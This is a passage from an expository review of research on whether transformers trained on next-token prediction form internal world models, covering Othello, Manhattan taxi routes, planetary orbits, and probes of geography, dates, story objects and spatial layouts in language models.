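Games are better evidence on the second condition, that training must favour using the information, but the incentive they provide is exceptionally strong. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves. A model that represents only which squares are empty can at best spread its probability evenly over all 30, for a loss of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. A model that represents the full board can reach log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Representing the board lowers the loss by about 1.6 bits on this one token, and by similar amounts throughout the game.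 The rare fact in the earlier example lowered it by an average of 0.0000085 bits per token, nearly 200,000 times less. Even with this strong incentive, the models Yuan and Søgaard trained still made many illegal moves after 2 million games.

Random play also covers the possibilities unusually well. Twenty million games are a tiny fraction of all Othello games, but they contain the common local patterns many times over, in many combinations. Writers, by contrast, don't vary the situations they describe at random. The rules of Othello also never change, whereas a model of ordinary text has to infer from context whether a passage comes from a physics textbook or a fairy tale.

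In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games at once, so the rules were no longer fixed. One pair of games was Othello and a variant with a slightly different rule for flipping discs. The model represented the board in much the same way for both games. Editing that representation in one game with a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using a probe trained on the same game. The representations differed most on the squares where the two rules were most likely to give different results. A few components in the middle layers tracked which game was in progress, and steering them shifted the model's predictions towards the chosen game.

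In the other pairing, the second game deletes trapped discs and allows many more moves, so its random games soon break the rules of Othello. Of 20 million such games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Othello after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most one after more than twelve. A longer sequence that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from ordinary Othello. On such sequences, a probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate, but a probe for the second game's board was only 67% accurate, though it worked well on typical sequences from the second game. The model had learned to track both kinds of board, but it tracked the second less accurately where that board hardly ever helped to predict the next move and so almost never affected the loss.

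## Taxi rides and planetary orbits: accurate prediction and failed tests

Probes and edits to the activations mostly confirmed that the Othello models tracked the board. Two other well-known experiments seemed to show accurate prediction without a world model. A transformer trained on taxi routes and another trained on planetary orbits both predicted almost perfectly but failed tests of whether they had learned the structure behind the data. In 2026, other researchers re-examined each case and reached quite different explanations.

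### Directions through Manhattan

The Othello results in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* were a side experiment. For the main one, Keyon Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions such as N, NW or E, followed by a token that ends the ride. The sequences leave out the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out where the taxi is to determine which turns are legal.

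They generated routes in three ways. The 2.9 million "shortest paths" each take the shortest route. For the 31 million "noisy shortest paths", they first changed the street lengths at random, much as traffic changes travel times. The 91 million "random walks" wander through the city and often pass the destination before returning to it.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of points were valid. The shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

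But a high share of legal moves can be almost no evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns fill up only near the end. They prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if its next-move predictions are exactly right in every situation, but the game shows that a model whose predictions are almost exactly right may have recovered none of them.

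Their own tests therefore use longer continuations. The *compression* test uses two routes that bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so if the model samples a continuation after the first, it should accept it after the second. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. The *distinction* test uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model accepts the right continuations after one route and rejects them after the other.

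The random-walk model scored almost perfectly on the distinction test but averaged only 0.50 out of 1 on compression. The other two models did badly on both tests, scoring 0.10 and 0.05 on compression and recognising less than a quarter of the continuations that should have separated two situations.

Detours exposed the same weakness. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the shortest-paths model's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Its training rides average about 40 tokens, and roughly two thirds of rides of that length would have no detour, so the model must have failed on most rides that had one. The random-walk model was much more robust. Even with detours at three turns out of four, it completed 74% of rides when the detours were random and 51% when each was the legal turn it had rated least likely.

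Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their program followed 6,400 generated routes along real streets, adding a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise continue. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model did not simply have the right map and make occasional mistakes.

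### Looking for the map in the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They computed one vector per intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits and subtracting the average for all intersections. On new rides, they predicted the taxi's position by choosing the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. In layer 18, this was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

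That adds little to the 99% accuracy of the earlier probe, which had already shown that the position is readable. The new evidence comes from editing the position in the model's activations. Suppose the taxi is at X and needs to go north to reach its destination, while from another intersection, T, it would need to go east. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the vector for X from the activations in layer 11 and added the vector for T. In 93% of 200 trials, the model's top prediction became the move that leads from T to the destination. This never happened without the edit, and it happened in only 8% of trials with the vectors of random intersections. In a larger set of trials, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

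A model could pass this test with only a list of legal turns for each intersection. A map also has to represent where each turn leads, and Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they added an intersection's vector to the activations, gave the model a move, and measured which other intersection's vector became more active. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each direction to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

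The first result is more convincing, although its score is lower. In the first test, the model itself has to produce the next intersection, whereas a trained probe might work out some of the neighbours from the positions alone, because much of Manhattan is a regular grid. A low score on the first test is harder to interpret. In a smaller model, the score fell during later training while the probe's accuracy rose, perhaps because the artificial prompt contains only one earlier position and the model had come to rely on several.

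The model uses the taxi's earlier positions to keep track of where it is. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing position information from the activations at all earlier moves reduced the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing all but the last six positions left it at 91.7%. Erasing information about the moves themselves barely changed the accuracy. The grid-walker transformers, by contrast, averaged all the moves so far.

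A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. This direction can be read with a typical error of 18°, and setting it to a chosen value makes the taxi travel roughly that way. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this part, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%. The model therefore has a used state, as defined at the start of the report, with separate mechanisms for making legal turns and approaching the destination.

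### How a model with a map gets lost

The vectors for different intersections overlap, which is called *superposition*. There are 4,516 vectors, but the activations have only 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation between the vectors lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a vector and its closest neighbour is 48°, whereas unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would be nearly perpendicular.

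As a result, activating one intersection partly activates others. If the signal for the right intersection has a strength of 400, its closest neighbour gets about 400 × 0.67 = 268, which leaves a gap of 132. If the signal drops to 170, the gap is only about 56. Beckmann and colleagues measured noise that was typically between 50 and 90, so a wrong intersection can then easily become the most active.

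Many such mistakes are harmless. The model tends to give similar vectors to intersections with the same legal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. If it confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and the earlier positions usually help it identify the correct intersection again.

The signal weakens most in situations that training almost never included. The test that produced the distorted map used destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. In some situations, the taxi had already made 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These made up 0.1% of situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move. When the researchers removed the noise from the position signal, the total probability of illegal moves fell by 63% to 90%, depending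 on the type of failure.

Overlap doesn't explain every failure. For 29% of the illegal moves, the most active wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the right one, and Beckmann and colleagues don't attribute these cases to superposition. The figure was 49% in the detour test, where the position signal seems to break down more generally because the situation is so unfamiliar.

Their analysis also changes what the compression test appears to measure. Of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, 94 failed the test, yet in every pair the activations after both routes encoded the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later in the rides, because the model has to accept every token of 30 continuations, which can be more than 80 moves long. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A high score can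 be misleading too. A smaller model scored 0.40 early in training, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides between distant points without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The 2024 estimate for this test was 51%, with a standard error of five points. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

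These gains show that the map works better when the model's estimate of the taxi's position is more certain. The model itself is no better at navigating, because the researchers had to supply the correct position. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so the failures may also have other causes.

The analysis does show that a distorted reconstruction doesn't imply a distorted internal map. The 2024 control ruled out random errors as the cause of the distortion, but not systematic ones, such as mistaking one intersection for another. The criticism of the model's reliability still stands. The model predicts legal turns almost perfectly on ordinary rides but gets lost on long or disrupted ones, so it has a detailed map but not a general world model.

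### The same city, different routes

The argument for a map is also much weaker for the models trained on more efficient routes. The table shows how the three models from the 2024 study scored on the measures Beckmann and colleagues used.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
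| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success in the hardest detour test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because those models have the same architecture. The noisy-paths model had less data than the random-walk model, about 1.7 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, but it went through its data five times rather than once. It processed more tokens in total, 8.4 billion, so too little training is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of route from the effect of the amount of distinct data.

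The 17.1% is far below the 92% accuracy of the 2024 probe on the same model, partly because the two figures measure different things. The 92% is an average over all positions, which a few busy intersections can dominate, whereas the 17.1% gives every intersection equal weight and requires 90% accuracy at each. The result also depends on how position is read from the model. In the shortest-paths model, a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged vectors. But edits based on the probe changed the next move as intended only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits based on the averages. So these models contain more information about position than the table suggests, but there is much less evidence that they use it.

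The likely reason is the same as for models trained on expert Othello games. A model trained on efficient routes has little need to learn every legal turn, because continuing towards the destination is often enough and the data never show what happens after a wrong turn. The efficient-route models did learn a working sense of direction. It is still unclear how the shortest-paths model finds the best route 97% of the time with so little sign of a precise map.

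All three taxi models predicted legal turns almost perfectly, but the tests clearly detected a map only in the model whose training data made it useful to know every legal turn. This is the most important result of the taxi experiments for the argument about world models.

### Legal turns first, exact positions later

Beckmann and colleagues also followed one smaller random-walk model through 300,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, its activations encoded the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, and its compass was almost as accurate as at the end of training. But only 22% of intersections could be told apart reliably, rising to 71% after 10,000 steps and 95% after 30,000. The share of rides between distant points that stayed on real streets rose later, from 49% after 10,000 steps to 87% after 45,000.

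The model first grouped intersections by their legal moves, then separated the intersections within each group. This order fits next-token training, because knowing the legal moves helps predict the next token, while the difference between two intersections with the same legal moves matters mostly for later tokens. Training can still teach that difference, because the model uses activations from earlier positions to predict later turns, so errors on those turns change how it represents the earlier positions.

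The smaller model was more reliable than the large one, completing 77% of rides in the hardest detour test. But it had gone through the data about four times, so the difference may be due to longer training rather than size.

### Training on more than the next token

Training on later tokens might help if distinctions that matter only later are slow to develop. Teoh and colleagues compared several training objectives on the random-walk data. They used six passes through the data because performance had not leveled off after one. With random detours at three turns out of four, ordinary next-token training gave valid routes in 85% of cases. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once raised this to 95%. Their own method, next-latent prediction, also reached 95%. It trains the model to predict its next last-layer activations as well as the next token.

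Next-latent prediction scored 0.71 on compression, compared with 0.65 for next-token training and 0.64 for predicting several tokens. It also used effectively 53 dimensions instead of 160. This fits the paper's claim that next-token training alone does little to make a transformer compress the past.

Beckmann and colleagues compared the next-latent model with a next-token model of the same size, trained for equally long. The clearest difference was in how well the models encoded streets. A probe read the next intersection correctly 94.8% of the time from the next-latent model and 81.9% from the next-token model. This is expected, since predicting the next activations requires information about where a turn leads. The next-latent model also made fewer errors about its position, at 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%. In the hardest detour test, though, its success rate was only one percentage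 point higher, at 78.5%.

Predicting several tokens can also teach a model false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues demonstrate this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), using a tiny linear model and two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. The model learns from the second route that D leads to E. When it must predict E, two steps after A, moving towards D reduces the error just as moving towards C does. Training therefore strengthens the model's link from A to D, although neither route contains that step.

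The effect was small in Zhong and colleagues' larger experiments. On an artificial street network, predicting four tokens instead of one lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.8% to 98.9%. They reversed part of this drop by also training the model to match its own later activations, an idea similar to next-latent prediction.

They then tried these objectives on the shortest-paths data from Manhattan. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the success rate was 69.2% for ordinary training, 71.6% for predicting eight tokens, and 73.3% with their additions. The original random-walk model had reached 99% under the same conditions with ordinary next-token training, so on this task, training on random walks helped far more than changing the objective.

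### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would go beyond accurate prediction and learn Newton's law.

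They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote the positions as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. They divided coordinates into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

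To test what produced the predictions, Vafa and colleagues developed an *inductive-bias probe*, which trains the model further on a small new task to see how it generalises. Despite the name, the probe doesn't read anything from the activations. If the model organises its inputs by the state of the world, it should also generalise by state.

Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The model learns from sequences of moves, then receives 100 examples in which each position has a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers repeat this with 100 different sets of examples. Write m(x) for the label that the retrained model gives to a new sequence x. Before rescaling, the two scores are

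R = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that end in the same state

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that end in different states

A model that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect R but a D of zero. On a scale where 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D, although its top predictions for the next move had always been legal. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 on R and 0.92 on D.

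Most of the models confused two states more often when the same moves were legal in both, as in the three middle positions on the line. The same happened with Othello boards. This resembles the early stage of the taxi model, when it had grouped intersections by legal moves but couldn't yet distinguish those within a group. Beckmann and colleagues show that such grouping can persist in a model that also represents position precisely, so it doesn't by itself mean that a model lacks a map. Pretraining still helped. After further training, a transformer pretrained on Othello moves identified the colour with more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

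For orbits, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer on small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, and compared the transformer with a learner that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They then tested Newton's law itself:

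F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of the predictions, the program returned five different formulas, including

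F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

None resembled Newton's law. When a simple learner with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found the correct law all five times.

The different formulas are weaker evidence than they seem for Vafa and colleagues' claim that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. All the predictions came from one retrained model, and the five "galaxies" were random samples from the same test set. The search shows that no simple formula fitted those predictions well, and a program that must return a formula anyway can easily return a different one each time.

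A more serious objection is that the orbits may not contain the necessary information. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass when the sun is far heavier, so the coordinates contain almost no information about one of the two masses in Newton's formula. The researchers reduced this problem in three ways. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. In the formula test, they added two true force values from every test system to the training data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That model did no better, and the search returned a force that shrinks exponentially with distance, so missing information can't explain the whole failure.

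Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They showed each model a planet's coordinates and ten force values, and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The researchers hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces, so this tested whether the models would recognise the law in unlabelled data, not whether they had learned it.

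### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than two on opposite sides of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which positions are close together. In the released model, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's vector had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the model can't calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers might still recover the distances in a nonlinear way, and the model's excellent predictions suggest that these layers recover much of the missing information.

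With simpler data, they found that fewer bins produced a much better spatial map. If V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

so halving the number of bins reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5. But fewer bins also make the predictions coarser.

The model can instead read and predict the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without tokens. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up as the model continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the model to handle such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, predicting numbers was more accurate than predicting tokens at every training set size they tried.

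However, when the improved model could use the last 100 positions, it apparently fitted an ellipse to the planet's past path and continued along it, as Kepler would have done, rather than calculating the motion from the force, as Newton would have. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the model's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9.

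Liu and colleagues then restricted the model to the last two positions, and the result reversed. Probes now read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's equations. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the current motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, so the only difficult part left to learn is the effect of gravity.

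The same equation weakens the evidence from the probes. Rearranged, it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three consecutive positions. A network that holds the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately therefore contains the direction and strength of the pull in a form that a linear probe can approximately read, whether or not it calculates them as a separate step. The probes could also read the strength of the force as a single number, which is better evidence because that number is not a weighted sum of positions. But Liu and colleagues did not edit the force to see whether the predicted path would change, so they showed that the force is a readable state but not that the model uses it.

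Their orbits were also simpler than those in the 2025 study. Each had a single planet, and the sun's pull followed the same formula every time, with no differences in mass. The experiment doesn't show that a model with a short context would pass the inductive-bias probe or produce Newton's law after further training. The 2025 finding about the original model therefore stands, but the explanation for it now includes the choice of tokens and the length of the context, not just a general weakness of learning by prediction.

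Neither change is an obvious fix for language models. Words have no natural coordinates that could replace their tokens, and a model given only the last two words would struggle to write a coherent sentence.

The orbit experiments challenge the two conditions more than the taxi experiments do. In the simpler data, the positions contain enough information to work out the force, and training pushed the model to predict them very accurately. Yet the model with the longer context, which fitted ellipses, made smaller errors than the one that encoded forces, because many past positions help to average out noise. Kepler's solution therefore had the lower loss. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's solution by shortening the context, which removed information that improved the predictions.

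An ellipse is still a world model in a reasonable sense. Every orbit in the training data was an ellipse, so a network that represents that shape has captured a real property of that world. In Mitchell's ranking, the network has an orrery and not a simulator. Newton's law would help if the sun became heavier or a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to handle such cases better, though they did not test this. The training data contained no such cases, so training did not reward the ability to handle them.

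## What models trained on ordinary text represent

Unlike a game or a taxi ride, ordinary text has no complete world state that researchers can compare with a model's activations, so they pick a small part of the world where they know the truth. Some use facts they can look up, such as where a city is. Others write short stories or invent small worlds in which they decide everything that happens.

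### Places and dates

The best-known early attempt to extract a literal map of the world from a language model is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which used the Llama 2 family of open language models. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through the models one at a time and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. The table shows the R² for names the probes had not seen in training.

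| | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Accuracy was lowest for New York, where many of the places were obscure schools, bridges and housing projects. Accuracy also fell when the researchers put ten random tokens in front of each name, which surprised them.

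A probe could score well even if the model had no map. Suppose the activations encode only which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training data and put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. They defined the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own was. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 7% to 16%, while random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position itself, because groupings that cross national borders could produce the same result.

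A later analysis of the same data, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), suggests that such groupings do play a part. The probe learned which features of a place or date to read, instead of having latitude and longitude fixed in advance. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, many of the place features picked out individual US states, and the date features picked out decades. Modell had rotated the features so that each responded to as narrow a range as possible, which favours this outcome. But the result shows that a linear probe can read state membership as well as coordinates from the activations.

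Word counts alone contain a rough map, so whether the models use their maps matters more than whether they have them. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activity correlated at 0.77 with release dates. They fixed its activity at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

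Modell ran a much larger test, using 1,400 works, 200 from each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The probe had fitted a curve through the activations, with each point on the curve corresponding to a year. Modell took the point for a target year, multiplied it by 100 and added it to the activations at the end of the work's title. The model's answers shifted towards the target year, though Modell claims only "some success". The edits worked best in layers 8 and 14 of 32 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because the activations at later tokens already encoded the date by that layer. The model remained about as likely to answer with a year as it was before the edits, except when the target year was in the 1950s.

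So the model uses this representation of dates, at least when the steering is strong. Modell steered only dates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses its representation of place in the same way.

### Objects that move during a story

Unlike a city, an object in a story can move from one sentence to the next, so a model that tracks the object has to infer its position from the input text.

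Early evidence that language models can track the states of objects was mixed. In 2021, researchers read these states from a model's activations, but in 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster showed that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*). Kim and Schuster then tested models directly, using numbered boxes whose contents moved around. Models trained only on text failed, even with 175 billion parameters. The first model to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also been trained heavily on code. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found the ability in open models with 13 billion parameters trained on an additional 500 billion tokens of code, and in models with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of code.

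Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that solving the boxes test was more like running a program than reading, so they wrote short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

The researchers gave the models an explicit test and an implicit one. In the explicit test, the model had to name the object's final location. In the implicit test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two continuations, one in which Sophia later picks up the key from the box and one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. The implicit test doesn't require skill at answering questions, so it suits models that have only been pretrained.

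The 48 human participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After excluding people who scored below 50% on a test, Drożdż and Heilbron found that participants averaged 75% accuracy when naming the location and 79% when choosing between two options. On the naming test, accuracy fell from 87% at the lowest level to 65% at the fourth, the highest that people attempted. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

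In the implicit test, the accuracy of Pythia models rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with around 70 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes at any level.

Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects with invented words such as "rint", or with things that can't go in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, so the models weren't just relying on the fact that keys tend to be in boxes.

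In every published example, however, the answer is the place where the object was last put, so a model can find it by looking up that one move, without keeping track of the rest of the room. No story describes someone moving a box with a key inside it, which would change the key's location without mentioning the key. In the published examples of the two simplest levels, the wrong continuation names a place that the story never mentioned, so a preference for repeated words would help a model choose correctly, though it evidently didn't help the smallest model much.

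Kim and Schuster asked what was in a given box, which requires checking every move into and out of it, while Drożdż and Heilbron asked where a given object was. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between their results. A model with 410 million parameters can follow one object through a short story, but it may not be able to list the contents of a drawer at the end.

The comparison with people is also less even than the title suggests, because a transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers. The study tested only outputs, so it can't show whether a model updates an internal scene or looks up the last move when needed. The results show the model size at which the ability appears, but not when it appears during training, because Drożdż and Heilbron tested only finished models.

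### Above, below and behind

Text can also describe how objects are arranged. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The sentences covered 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

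The probes' perfect performance is unsurprising because each sentence names the relation. A function that looks for the word "above" in the input would do as well, so this result doesn't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a learned world model.

In a spatial model, "above" and "below" should be opposite directions, and "above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues compared such sums with the actual directions for four diagonal relations. The average cosine similarity was only 0.40 in the full activations, but 0.99 in just the three dimensions that captured most of the variation between the relations. Directions match much more easily in three dimensions than in thousands, so 0.99 makes the arrangement look neater than it is.

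They also added each direction to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. Over 600 trials, the model gave the intended answer 74% of the time. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that a phrase of several tokens, such as "in front of", is harder to isolate, but that would not explain the failure for "behind", which is a single word.

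Even a successful edit may not have moved the object in an internal scene. It may only have made the word "above" more likely. Tehenan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. A stronger test would be to edit one object's position and ask about another, for example to move the cup up and ask whether a book to its left has moved with it. The Othello interventions were more convincing because changing a disc changed which moves were legal elsewhere on the board.

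### Layouts that models form but do not use

Models can also learn a new layout from a prompt. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated words on a grid and gave a language model the sequence of words visited on a random walk across it. After enough steps, the arrangement of the model's activations for the words came to match the grid, although training had not connected the words in this way.

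In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a layout. They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. When the walk was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to continue it in their reply, they often failed, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply. The activations matched the layout equally well in both cases.

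The second task required the models to use the layout in a new way. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and then asked for the partner of another word. On the grid of 16 words, the models got about 40% right. With a one-step rule, a model could get 33% right on that grid by naming any word that had appeared next to the given one in the walk.

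Some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. In the example pairs, the words' activations mirrored the grid less well than they had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

This may happen because attention mixes information from recent words into each word's activations, and in a random walk the recent words are always close by on the grid. Words near each other on the grid would then end up with similar activations whether or not anything later depends on the similarity. The layout would be a by-product, much as averaging moves gave the grid-walker networks more detail than their task required.

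Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. These models are more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

The failure also depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the test problem. Each solved problem had its own random walk, example pairs and answer. Its grid had the same shape as the test grid but the words were in different places, so the demonstrations gave no information about where any word was on the test grid. Accuracy still rose in all nine models they tested, and it also rose when the demonstrations used a different shape.

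A probe could read the final layout from the activations about equally well with and without the demonstrations, so the demonstrations didn't improve the representation of the layout. They did change where the activations encoded it, since a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the layout from the activations of three Qwen3 models that had not been through post-training and, as a control, erased the same number of random dimensions. Erasing the layout lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and this difference was larger with demonstrations than without. The models therefore seem to rely on the layout more when given demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues caution that this reliance is partial and that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that can't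 be the answer.

These studies show that the same model may use a readable state on some prompts but not on others. An intervention that succeeds or fails on one prompt therefore doesn't show whether the model uses that state on other prompts.

### A fact learned for one kind of question

Something similar happens with facts that a model learns in training. If a model stored "Paris is the capital of France" once, in a form every task could use, learning it for one kind of question should make it available for others. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, using 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a version with 32 billion. They tested 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether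 a statement is true.

Let E(f, t) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact f in format t. Let E(t) be the first checkpoint at which it can handle that format at all, which Elhelo and colleagues defined as getting at least a quarter of the facts right. If the model has a single shared store, then

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, any other format), E(t) )

If the model can answer an open question about the French capital from checkpoint 30 onward and can handle multiple choice from checkpoint 50 onward, it should answer the multiple-choice version of that question correctly by checkpoint 50.

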